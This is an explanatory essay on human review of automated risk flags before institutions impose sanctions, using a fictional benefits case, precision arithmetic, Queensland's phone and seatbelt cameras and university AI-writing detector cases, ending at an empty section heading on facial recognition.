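# Human review of automated risk flags before institutional sanctions

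## From automated flag to sanction: the stages and the terms

Human review of automated risk flags means that a person examines cases software has marked as suspicious before an institution penalises anyone over them. Many kinds of institution now use such software. Benefit agencies compare claims with payroll records. Universities put essays through plagiarism and AI-text detectors, banks screen transactions for signs of money laundering, and online platforms scan posts and accounts for breaches of their rules. Employers monitor attendance and output, and some police forces score people on their risk of offending. Regulators use similar tools on firms. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings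 and possible insider trading.

An automated flag may lead to nothing, or it may end with a claimant losing her income or a student losing his place. Several steps lie between the flag and the sanction, and people often use one word for two or three of them, so this section follows a single case and names each step as it happens.

### One case, from the list to the appeal

In this fictional example, Dana Reyes receives a monthly housing allowance and must report any change in her earnings within thirty days. Each month, the benefits office's software compares its list of recipients with payroll data from employers. In May, the software finds a 900-euro payment to her from a warehouse firm that does not appear in her claim, and her name goes onto a list.

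That entry is a risk flag, an automated output that marks a person, account or case as possibly in breach of a rule. Dana may have hidden a job. Or she may have reported it by telephone to a clerk who never typed it in, the payroll file may have confused her with another Dana Reyes, or the money may be late pay for work she did before her claim. If she broke no rule, the flag is a false positive. The base rate is the share of people or cases checked that are real breaches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real breaches. If real breaches are rare enough, precision can be low even when the software seldom flags an honest claimant.

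The British government runs a large scheme of this sort, which matches the payroll and benefit records of councils, health bodies, pension funds and others. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice*, updated in May 2026, describes the matching as an automated process that involves no decisions. A match may point to an inconsistency, but nobody may assume fraud, error or any other explanation until a person has investigated. The matches go to hundreds of separate bodies, and the notice states the policy but does not show what each body does with its matches.

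In Dana's office, an officer now opens her file. This is the review stage, when a person examines a flag and decides what, if anything, follows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes this kind of work as a loop of monitoring the system's output, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The framework includes doing nothing among the possible results, which matters because an officer with a list of suspects can easily feel that she has to act on each of them.

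She needs corroboration, meaning evidence for a breach that does not come from the system that raised the flag. A statement from the warehouse firm would qualify, but a second run of the match or a high risk score calculated from the same payroll line would not. If she instead finds a note of a phone call in which Dana reported the job on time, she closes the case. This is an override, a reviewer's decision that departs from what the system indicated. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, uses a broader term. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), intervening covers overriding, suspending or disregarding an output.

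This kind of override helps only Dana. If the payroll feed is faulty, it may have put two hundred other people on the list. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results across many cases and has the system recalibrated or redesigned. One person can do both jobs, but an officer who clears Dana without reporting the feed leaves anyone else it wrongly flagged on the list.

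Reading a file can also be an empty exercise. Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result, and each of those can be missing on its own. An officer who sees a score but no payroll line lacks the information. With three minutes per file she lacks the time. If her manager has to countersign every clearance but no confirmation, she has the authority in her job description and not much of it at her desk. In the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the regulator adopts a similar list from academic work by Sterz and colleagues, with one addition: the reviewer must also have "fitting intentions", that is, she must actually want to catch the system's mistakes. An office that rewards staff for the number of penalties they process will struggle with that one. (Courts and data protection authorities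 apply their own tests of when a human was really involved.)

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. An officer with this bias would search Dana's file for signs of a hidden job and overlook the note of her phone call.

In the version of the story with no phone note, the officer still has several options. She can take no action, or write to Dana to explain how to report earnings and offer an appointment. She can also hold back part of the June payment while she makes enquiries, or open a formal procedure. A formal procedure is a process with a stated allegation, a right to reply and a recorded finding, and it may end in a sanction.

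She opens the procedure. The letter to Dana states the allegation that she has worked at the warehouse since April without declaring it. Dana replies with a payslip and a copy of the form she sent in, postmarked twelve days after the deadline. The office had suspected concealment, but it concludes that she reported the job late and fines her fifty euros. Dana appeals, and an official who had no part in the case reviews it from the beginning. He agrees that the form was late but cancels the fine, because Dana had been in hospital that month and nobody had asked about the delay.

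### Flag, finding, sanction

A flag is a reason to investigate, a finding is a conclusion based on evidence, and a sanction is a penalty or loss of rights that an institution imposes because it holds that someone broke a rule. In Dana's case, the flag pointed to a hidden job, but the finding concerned a late form. The appeal removed the sanction and left the finding in place.

A flag, a finding and a sanction can each occur without the others. Most lists contain flags that never lead to a finding. A neighbour's letter can lead to a finding without a flag, and an office can find a breach but decide that it is too small to punish. The troubling case is a sanction that rests only on a flag. If the office had fined Dana because her name was on the list, it would have treated the flag as a finding when it was only a reason to investigate, and held that she broke a rule without establishing which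 rule or how.

This slippage can easily happen by accident. A clerk writes "flagged for fraud" in a file, and two years later a colleague in another department reads it as "fraud". The standard vocabulary of enforcement guards against this if people keep to it. Karanicolas uses a definition of regulatory enforcement that covers detecting, investigating and prosecuting noncompliance. A flag belongs to detection, and an investigation has to follow before anybody has a finding to act on.

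In benefit cases, recovering an overpayment is not a sanction, but adding a fine is. If Dana had received 200 euros too much because of the late form, the office could ask for it back. This would correct her account and would not require that anyone broke a rule. Still, a repayment demand and a fine may feel identical to someone with no savings, and a demand for a debt that never existed can do as much damage as any fine.

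A provisional measure is a temporary hold, such as a suspended payment or locked account, that an institution imposes before it has established anything. If the officer had held back part of Dana's June allowance, she would have been short of rent just as if the office had punished her. The hold differs from a sanction because the office imposes it to prevent further loss while it checks, and owes her the money if the check finds nothing. If a hold has no end date and nobody is working on the file, those differences disappear and it is in effect a sanction. The EDPS checklist lists "withdrawal of funds" alongside disciplinary proceedings as examples of decisions that more than one person should oversee independently. That pairing makes sense if one considers the effect on the person more than the institution's name for the measure.

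An offer of help is at the other end. The letter explaining how to report earnings makes no allegation and needs no finding, and Dana can ignore it. The last condition is the most important, because if the office records her silence and later counts it against her, the letter is really a demand.

### Four ways to place the human

In Dana's case, a person looked at the flag before anything happened to her. The same software, with the same error rate, can be used in quite different arrangements, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens after a flag if no officer comes to work.

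| Arrangement | In the benefits office | If no person acts | Automated sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | Dana's name appears on a list; an officer decides what to do about it | Nothing happens to her | No |
| Approval | The software recommends a fine; an officer must approve it | Nothing happens to her | No, if the officer really decides |
| Veto | The software schedules a fine for 1 June; an officer may stop it before then | She pays | Disputed |
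| Appeal only | The fine takes effect at once; a person looks if Dana appeals | She pays | Yes |

An automated sanction is one that takes effect without a human decision in the individual case. The four arrangements apply equally to holds. A bank whose software locks an account overnight, for example, has automated a provisional measure, which may be quite serious, but not yet a sanction.

Engineers have made similar distinctions for decades. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, and three of the arrangements appear on it almost word for word. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level seven it acts and then informs the human. The flag-only arrangement fits the scale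 badly because the software proposes no action. It fits better with a later refinement that Shneiderman also describes, which separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, because software that only raises a flag stops after the analysis.

Shneiderman dislikes the scale because its single line implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He argues that a system can have a lot of both. The benefits office, for example, could automate the collection of payslips, call notes and earlier reports, so that the officer has them all when she opens the file, and still leave the whole decision to her.

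The popular "loop" labels are best avoided here because their meanings vary between publications. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, uses "human-in-the-loop" for a system that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) applies "human-over-the-loop" to its example of a nurse who must approve or override an output before anything happens. Both describe what the table lists as approval.

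A sanction is clearly automated when a person reviews it only on appeal. The reviewer may correct the sanction, but only after it has been imposed, so the review does not make the original decision a human one. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, likewise treats human intervention as one of the safeguards that may have to accompany an automated decision where the law permits one.

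Approving a recommendation falls outside the definition, but in some offices only narrowly. The EDPS argued in 2025 that if an officer accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes effectively equivalent to an automated one. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 paper by Wagner. The EDPS does not claim that every system that makes recommendations is an automated decision-maker, but it proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the institution should presume automation and design its oversight accordingly.

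The main dispute is whether an officer's power to veto fines counts as human involvement, and two reasonable definitions give opposite answers. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* defines a system as fully automated only if its output and the resulting action occur without any human involvement or oversight. An officer who watches the queue of scheduled fines and can stop any of them provides oversight, so the fines are not fully automated under this definition. The Data Protection Commission tells the public that processing is automated when no human intervenes in it. Under that definition, if the officer never touched Dana's case, its processing was automated, even if he stopped other fines that week.

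In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on European data protection law, Binns and Veale (2021) give a reason to prefer the second reading. They do not discuss vetoes, but they point out that a process can have adequate human input overall and still leave some people with none. This happens in a veto queue if the software schedules a hundred fines and an officer reads only five files and stops those five fines. The process has involved a human, but no human has reviewed the other ninety-five cases. Binns and Veale also note that "the decision" is hard to locate in a process with several stages. In Dana's case it might be the match, the rule that turns a match into a scheduled fine, or the officer's silence on 31 May. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought its most significant point was that attention to the final step hides how much the earlier automated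 steps have already shaped it.

Under the definition above, Dana's fine is an automated sanction if the officer never opened her file, but not if he read it, agreed with the fine and let the date pass, because he then made a decision even though he pressed no button. The payment system produces the same entry in both cases, so an office that logs only its vetoes cannot tell Dana whether an officer reviewed her file.

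## How often a flag is right, and what a second look adds

Suppose the benefits office gives up its veto queue and has an officer read every flagged file before the office acts on it. How much this helps depends on how many flags were wrong and whether the officer tends to make mistakes in the same cases as the software.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision depends on the base rate, b, and on two properties of the software. The detection rate, d, is the share of real breaches that it flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of innocent people it flags. Then:

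precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose the office checks 100,000 recipients, 1% of whom have broken a reporting rule. The software flags 90% of those who broke the rule and 5% of those who didn't. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 rule-breakers and wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 99,000 recipients. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 900 ÷ 5,850, or about 15%.

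This software catches 90% of rule-breakers and clears 95% of honest claimants, yet about 85% of the people it flags did nothing wrong. Honest claimants so outnumber rule-breakers that the 5% wrongly flagged are a larger group than the 90% of rule-breakers who are caught. An officer who took the 95% to mean that a flag is right 95% of the time would be badly mistaken, because only about 15% of flags are right.

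With the same software, two thirds of the flags would be right at a base rate of 10%, but fewer than 2% would be right at a base rate of one in a thousand. An office that tests its software on a group it already suspects and then runs it on everybody should therefore expect a much smaller share of its flags to be right than in the trial.

Offices often have to guess the base rate. New South Wales began enforcing its seatbelt law with roadside cameras in July 2024. According to the NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences*, the rate of non-compliance in the first three weeks was about two and a half times what the government had expected. If the benefits office had underestimated its base rate by the same factor, the true precision of its flags would be about 32% rather than 15%.

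### What the officer adds

The officer then reads all 5,850 files and upholds 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and 495 false ones, and precision rises to about 63%. If she instead upholds half of the false flags, 2,475 of them remain and precision is only about 26%.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any check, the odds that a given recipient is in breach are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by d ÷ f, which is 18, giving 18 to 99. The officer's decision to uphold the flag multiplies them by 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5, giving 171 to 99. If an officer upholds true and false flags at the same rate, she multiplies the odds by one, so her review does not improve precision, however many flags she rejects.

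Even the good officer leaves 495 innocent people facing a sanction, more than a third of everyone whose flag she upholds. To reach 95% precision without losing any more true cases, she could wrongly uphold only 45 of the 4,950 false flags, fewer than one in a hundred. That is hard to do from the file alone, which is one reason to hear from the person concerned before deciding.

In her review, she also clears 45 people who were in breach. The software never flagged another 100, so the office now misses 145 of the 1,000 breaches.

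### When officer and software make the same mistake

This reasoning holds only if 10% is the officer's error rate on files that the software wrongly flagged. The office is more likely to have measured the rate on other files, such as training files picked at random from honest claimants. The software flagged the innocent people on the list because something in their data looked like a breach. It may look like a breach to the officer too, so the officer's error rate on their files may be higher than 10%.

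The reviewer's errors are independent of the software's if, among innocent people, she is no more likely to be wrong about those it flagged than about the rest. Suppose instead that 40% of the false flags, 1,980 of them, come from payroll records that contain another person's wages, and that she checks each flag by looking at the same payroll record. Even if she is diligent, she upholds all 1,980 because the record she checks contains the same error. She does as well on the other 2,970 false flags as she did in training, and upholds 297. The flags she upholds then include 2,277 false ones and 855 true ones, so precision is about 27%, almost as low as if she had upheld half of the false flags.

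The value of adding a second officer with the same skills depends on whether her errors are independent of both the software's and her colleague's. If they were, about 812 true cases and 50 false ones would remain flagged, and precision would reach 94%. If she reads the same payroll record and reasons in the same way, she confirms whatever her colleague confirmed, and the second review adds nothing. This is the practical reason to seek corroboration, such as by calling the employer.

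A second look helps even more when the officer and the software tend to make errors on different files. An officer who finds the note of Dana's phone call has evidence the software never had, and she may be especially accurate on the files the software handled worst.

### Workload and the threshold

At 20 minutes a file, 5,850 flags take 1,950 hours to review, and reviewers spend 1,650 of those hours on people who did nothing wrong. A list of this length every month would occupy about thirteen full-time officers. An office that could spare only 300 hours would have three minutes for each file.

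The software often gives each case a score, and the office flags cases above some threshold. Raising the threshold shortens the list but misses more real breaches. The middle row below is the example so far. The other two rows use invented rates for a strict threshold, which flags 70% of breaches and 1% of innocent people, and a loose one, which flags 98% and 15%.

| Threshold | Real breaches flagged, of 1,000 | Innocent people flagged | Precision before review | Hours of review | False flags upheld, at 10% |
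|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 990 | 41% | 563 | 99 |
| Middle | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 1,950 | 495 |
| Loose | 980 | 14,850 | 6% | 5,277 | 1,485 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 80 real breaches to the list and takes the office about 3,300 more hours, or 42 hours for each additional breach. The officer also upholds flags against 990 more innocent people. The table favors the loose threshold because its figures are calculated as if she would still uphold only 10% of false flags with nearly three times as many files to read.

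The right threshold depends on what a flag leads to, since an office can tolerate many more mistakes when the result is a letter of advice than when it is a fine. The office's list of flagged people does not include the breaches the software missed, so estimating how many there were requires checking a sample of the people it did not flag.

### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Queensland's roadside cameras have led to fines since November 2021. They photograph the front seats of every passing vehicle, and image-recognition software looks for drivers using phones and people not wearing seatbelts properly. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* names the supplier as Acusensus, a listed company.

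According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), the system then sends flagged images to the supplier and deletes the rest. An employee of the supplier looks at each flagged image, and those that show no offence are also deleted. The remaining images go to the Queensland Revenue Office, where staff decide whether there was an offence and issue the fine.

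The state's auditor published the volumes for 2024 in the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025):

| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by the supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

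The percentages are approximate. The software can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so 208.4 million is not a count of vehicles. The fines also include some that the authorities later withdrew.

The supplier's staff rejected about 95% of the software's flags, and the Revenue Office declined to fine in about 17% of the cases that reached it. If every fine was correct and nobody rejected a real offence, about 4% of the flags were correct, although the software wrongly flagged only about 1.2% of the assessments in which there was no offence. False flags outnumbered true ones by more than twenty to one because real offences were so rare among the 208.4 million assessments.

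The low precision is partly deliberate. According to the Queensland Audit Office, the large number of reviews at the supplier lets people check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves. The software still greatly reduces the work people have to do. At ten seconds per image, the 2.7 million reviews would take 7,500 hours, compared with about 579,000 hours to review all 208.4 million assessments.

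The audit lists the human checks among the controls that support accuracy and fairness. One person at the supplier looks at each flagged photograph, and two people at the Revenue Office review every potential offence. The auditor also notes that the transport department has not completed a full ethical risk assessment of the programme and still needs to assess how complete and effective its safeguards are. The auditor confirmed that people review the images, but the published figures do not measure how often those people are right.

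The Queensland Government tells drivers on its public information page, *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, that suspect images go from the AI to the Revenue Office. The page leaves out the supplier's staff, who reject far more images than anyone else in the process.

### What a rejection rate can show

A rejection rate of 95% is good evidence that the supplier's staff are not approving every image, and it shows that a fine based on the software's flag alone would have been indefensible. But it does not show that the staff reject the right images. In the benefits example, the officer rejects 4,500 of 5,850 flags, or 77%, and 855 of the 1,350 cases upheld are real. An officer who upheld 1,350 cases at random would also reject 77%, but only about 208 of the upheld cases would be real.

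A low rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. The Revenue Office issued fines in 83% of its cases. The supplier's staff may have already removed most of the bad ones, or the office's own officers may have been too ready to agree, and the case volumes fit either explanation. The office may also have dropped some of the other 17% for reasons unrelated to the AI's accuracy, such as an unreadable number plate.

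The programme also has a more direct check. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), an audit office official told a parliamentary committee that the transport department checks the AI's accuracy weekly and uses the results to train the model further. According to the audit office's own audit, these checks test whether the AI's results are consistent with human assessments. This is useful, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the software and the human assessor both mistake a wallet for a phone, the check counts the result as correct. Training the software on human judgements should reduce false flags, but over time it may also make the remaining errors more like those of the people who check it.

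A reviewer who sees only the photo can't catch some errors. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, mentions that cameras of this type led to a ticket for an Indian priest whose long beard hid his seatbelt from the overhead view. At the Queensland hearing, the committee's chair, James Lister, described constituents who had medical reasons for not wearing a belt. One had kept a doctor's letter in the glove box for 38 years, and police officers had always accepted it. After the cameras arrived, the driver was fined and had a new form to fill in. Revenue Office staff can check the state's licensing database for registered exemptions, but they can't see a letter kept in the car.

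The same limit affects a large share of the fines. A driver is liable if a front-seat passenger is not properly belted, and the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Impact Analysis Statement* (2026) counts over 52,000 passenger cases among about 78,000 camera-detected seatbelt fines between January 2024 and February 2026. It also reports that some courts have found no offence where the driver had taken some steps to make sure the passenger was belted. A photograph can show that the belt was off, but not whether the driver asked the passenger to put it on. On those courts' reading, a fine could therefore be wrong even if every reviewer read the image correctly.

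The New South Wales government reported more than 11,400 penalties in the first 21 days but not the number of flags behind them, so the rejection rate can't be calculated. About three quarters of the penalties were for wearing a belt incorrectly, so reviewers were mostly judging how belts were worn. *Buckle up*, a later NSW Government release, describes proper use as a lap belt low and firm across the hips, with the sash over the chest and mid-shoulder. This is harder to judge than whether the belt was on, because two careful people could easily disagree about where somebody's mid-shoulder is.

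In Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), state MP Michael Berkman asked for the figures that would help most: the false-positive and false-negative rates from the system's accuracy tests, and the share of fines that drivers had contested successfully. The transport minister gave no rates and referred him to the Treasurer, so Berkman put the same question to the Treasurer that April. Figures on successful challenges would be informative but incomplete, because drivers who are sure they are innocent may still pay to avoid going to court. The false-negative rate is especially hard to check afterwards because the system deletes every image it does not flag. This protects the privacy of millions of drivers but also destroys the evidence of any offence the system missed.

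### The doubled demerit points

In September 2023, the Queensland government announced that its camera programme had been giving some drivers too many demerit points, which can lead to the loss of a driver's licence. A second seatbelt offence within a year can attract double points, but for an unbelted passenger, the doubling applies only if the passenger is under 16, according to the Queensland Government's *Double demerit points*. Before the cameras, a police officer at the roadside could check the passenger's age. From 1 November 2021 to 31 August 2023, the camera system doubled the points for passenger offences without that check.

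In *Camera Detected Offence Program*, the transport minister, Mark Bailey (2023), told parliament that this design fault had affected 1,842 licence holders. The government maintained that it had recorded all the offences correctly and the fines were right. If so, the people who reviewed the images made no mistake in deciding whether there had been an offence. Better reviewers would not have helped, because the system applied the points later, under a rule that nobody was checking case by case. The 2024 privacy assessment notes that "decisions about offences are not automated". That is accurate about the offences, but the extra points look very much like an automated sanction attached to a fine that a person had reviewed.

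The department took 22 months to find the fault, which it did by analysing the offences the system had issued. This was systemic oversight in Gaube and colleagues' sense.

News reports differed on how many drivers were wrongly suspended. Information Age reported 121, while Barton, in *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended*, gave 626. The lower figure leaves out drivers whose suspensions had ended. According to the Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023), 121 Queensland licence holders were serving a suspension on the day of the announcement and another 505 had already served one, for a total of 626.

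Neither total includes drivers with licences from elsewhere. Eleven of them had lost their authority to drive in Queensland and not yet regained it, which brings the count to 637. The government also lists 43 non-Queensland licence holders as formerly sanctioned, but doesn't specify the sanction. If all 43 had lost their authority to drive, the total would be 680. These figures come from the department's initial review of its data. Barton's report also describes almost 2,000 people as incorrectly fined, but by the government's account the fault affected only the points.

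The government told drivers who were still suspended not to drive until the department had dealt with their individual cases. In June 2026, the department proposed letting drivers nominate an adult passenger to be fined instead. It also proposed removing demerit points from passenger seatbelt offences, so that double points could no longer apply.

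## What a reviewer does with a flag

Much of a good review is dull checking, such as confirming passengers' ages, a step Queensland's camera system left out. The order of the checks matters because an officer who looks first for proof of guilt can build a convincing case on a payroll record that belongs to someone else.

### Working through a file

The officer in the benefits office first checks that the record is accurate and belongs to the right person, because otherwise she could do everything else properly and still fine the wrong Dana Reyes. For this she needs the original payroll line, with the date of birth, the employer and the weeks the payment covers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation in Washington, has published advice on such reviews with a group of benefits advocates. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) recommend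 that staff see the raw data as well as the system's interpretation of it. They also point out that claimants can spot a bad match between databases better than staff can, because they know when a record isn't theirs. A five-minute phone call to Dana may therefore settle a question that the officer couldn't settle from the file.

Next she finds out why the software flagged the case. A reason is useful if it describes something she can check. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) gives the example of an account whose flow of money rose sixfold before it paid seven new recipients within thirty minutes. An analyst can look at those payments and ask about them. If she has only a risk score of 87, she doesn't know what to check, so she will probably read the whole file for anything odd, which most files contain. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff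 to know which factors counted, how heavily, and how confident the system was, but they also warn that unnecessary explanations can do harm.

Before the reviewer looks for more evidence against Dana, she lists the innocent explanations and checks the easiest ones. Gaube and colleagues separate three ways a reviewer can miss evidence for an innocent explanation. She may not have access to it, for example because the call notes are in a system she can't open. It may be available but buried on page forty, where she doesn't notice it. Or she may notice it and misread it, mistaking the note of a phone call for an excuse Dana thought of later. A better search screen would help with only the first two problems.

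If no innocent explanation holds up, she looks for corroboration from outside the system. Software designers sometimes use "corroboration" more loosely. Nahimana and Gaba describe a layer that combines the scores of several models as a source of "score corroboration", but all their models use the same transactions. In their test on synthetic data, adding this layer to the best single model cut the number of alerts from 72 to 65 and the number of real laundering cases among them from 64 to 59. That may be a reasonable trade-off for an office short of staff, but an officer who treats the combined score as a second source of evidence about a customer is counting the same payments twice.

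Some rules also require intent. Accusing Dana of fraud, unlike finding that her form was late, means claiming that she meant to deceive the office. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban consider software badly suited to this judgement because it takes in limited information and can't adapt to cases outside its model. The officer needs Dana's own account, her history of reporting changes, and any letters that told her what to report. If the office never sent such letters, that is evidence too. Without this step, an office will treat confused people as dishonest, most often where its own forms are hardest to understand.

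She then chooses a response and records her reasons. The record should cover what she checked, what she found, and which innocent explanations she ruled out and how. Offices often make the mistake of documenting only the cases they uphold. If the officer clears Dana without writing down why, next month's match will flag the same payment and a colleague will have to start from the beginning. Nobody will be able to see that the same faulty payroll feed caused forty cleared flags in a row.

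### Arranging the work

A diligent officer can follow all these steps and still do badly if the office has arranged her work badly. The software's score is one source of trouble. If she sees a high score first, she may read the rest of the file in its light, so many designers would have her form a view before she sees it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which wrong outputs swayed people less when they had made their own judgement first, and they advise agencies to experiment with the order. (The next section looks at experiments on reviewers.)

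Even if the score is hidden, the officer knows the file is on a list of suspects. The office could mix in some files that the software didn't flag, so that she wouldn't know which ones were flagged. This would also help the office estimate how many breaches its software misses. But officials would be going through the private affairs of people they have no reason to suspect, so the office would need to keep the number of unflagged files small.

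A second reviewer is the most popular safeguard, and the EU's AI Act will require two people to verify some biometric matches separately. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example and found that two designated overseers may each leave the checking to the other. The second officer should therefore start from the file rather than her colleague's conclusion, and ideally have a separate task, such as calling the employer.

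Separating the investigator from the decision-maker addresses a different weakness. Someone who has spent two weeks building a case against Dana will not want to find out that it was wrong, and a colleague new to the case has less to lose. But the colleague sees only what the investigator put in the file. According to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, deciding officials in US benefits hearings often defer to the system, or lack the means to reach a different result because its criteria have replaced all others. An independent decision-maker whose file contains only a score also lacks the means to reach a different result.

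Reviewers also need the authority to close a case. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask agencies to state whether staff may overrule the system or only adjust its result, and to document any requirement that staff justify departing from it. As an administrator, I would be wary of any process that requires a page of reasons to clear a flag but only one click to uphold it.

 Staff will take the quick option when the queue is long.

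Reviewers lack time more than anything else, and offices usually buy the software to save it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff numbers to grow with the number of algorithmic decisions, which would offset some of the hoped-for savings. They also suggest that an agency that can't review its decisions promptly should consider presuming in the claimant's favour. The burden of the delay would then at least fall on the agency, which can hire more reviewers.

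Quotas for upheld flags do more direct damage. If 15% of the benefits office's flags are right and managers expect officers to uphold 30%, at least half of the people whose flags they uphold to meet the quota must be innocent. Targets for speed have a similar effect, because agreeing with the software is usually the fastest way to finish a file. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the things that undermine oversight. Managers can still learn from these figures without setting targets. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that senior staff investigate if the share of cases in which staff overrule the system suddenly drops.

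There is less evidence for these arrangements than the confident lists in policy documents suggest. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research does not clearly show which techniques work in benefits offices, and they draw partly on a workshop and advocates' experience. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, to see whether people could use it, but they did not measure whether it reduced mistakes.

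### AI-writing detectors in universities

The corroboration rule has been tested most publicly in universities. An AI-writing detector estimates how much of an essay a language model wrote, and the estimate can be wrong. Even a correct estimate doesn't establish a breach. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) explains that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed. A university therefore needs evidence that the student used AI and that the rules for that assignment did not allow it.

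Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* (2025) strongly advises instructors against using a detector's result as the only evidence. University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* goes further and denies that detector scores or an academic's instincts alone are credible evidence. It requires the university to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities and does not allow staff to treat silence or a lack of drafts as guilt. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales, says in its *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* that a university should tell the student in writing what breach it suspects and why, and hand over the relevant evidence, including the detector's report.

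None of this requires a university to give up its detector. University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* defends keeping one, and says critics wrongly assume that a high score automatically leads to an allegation. That is a fair answer if Melbourne's staff follow its procedures, but the Australian Catholic University (ACU) had a similar rule on paper.

ACU's staff guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, described the software company Turnitin's detector as a possible initial flag. Lecturers were not to refer a student on that evidence alone. In October 2025, Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that internal ACU documents showed nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). ACU called those figures "substantially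 overstated" but gave no total of its own in its reply. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that around half of the confirmed breaches involved unauthorised or undisclosed AI use.

These figures don't show how many students ACU wrongly accused, and the university declined to say. If the ABC's total of 6,000 is right, about 1,500 referrals, a quarter of the total, were dismissed, but some of those may have had nothing to do with AI. A dismissal may also mean only that the evidence was too weak. The total counts cases, and one student can have several.

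ACU and the ABC also disagree about the corroboration rule. The university said that it immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay the detector had marked as 84% AI-written, asked for further evidence and received a copy of his essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. ACU may have dismissed such cases quickly once an investigator opened the file, but students would still have had to wait for that to happen. In one letter, the university attributed a ten-week wait to the volume of referrals and a lack of staff.

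Integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice ACU says it has ended. This reversed the burden of proof by making students find evidence to answer the detector's percentage score. ACU's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) announced that the university would switch off the detector from 17 March that year, as a pilot. Lecturers may still refer students they suspect, but they need supporting evidence.

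Good corroboration is hard to find in this setting. ACU's guidance suggested looking for signs such as invented references, very short editing times and an absence of typing errors. An invented reference is fairly strong evidence because anyone can check whether the source exists. The absence of typing errors is nearly worthless as evidence, since a careful student with a spellchecker can also produce an essay without them. Short editing times are stronger evidence than that but weaker than an invented reference, because the student may have written the essay in another program and pasted it in.

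Even apparently invented references can have an innocent explanation. In one OIA case, a postgraduate said that such references in their essay were recording errors, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university still upheld the allegation. The University of Sydney notes that common AI tools can also generate drafts and revision histories, so drafts still support a student's account, but less than they used to.

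An interview about the essay, or viva, can provide evidence the detector never had, if it takes place soon enough and the reviewer records the student's answers accurately. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student who received a mark of zero after a viva in which the university decided that the student did not understand the work well. The student had used the writing tool Grammarly, believing this was allowed, and objected that the viva took place long after submission. The OIA found the complaint justified. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes another case, in which a student told the panel about looking up synonyms on Google and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase.

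The clearest failure concerned an autistic student who had supplied planning notes. A panel compared the essay with some of the student's other work, found misconduct and gave it zero. According to the OIA summary, the student pointed out on appeal that the software had flagged an earlier essay and the university had then accepted that no AI was involved. That false positive was a good reason to doubt the second flag, because a detector that misreads someone's style once may well do so again. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that the ombudsman upheld the complaint because the university had not properly considered the student's points and evidence. The university looked again and found no misconduct.

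### Facial recognition matches as leads

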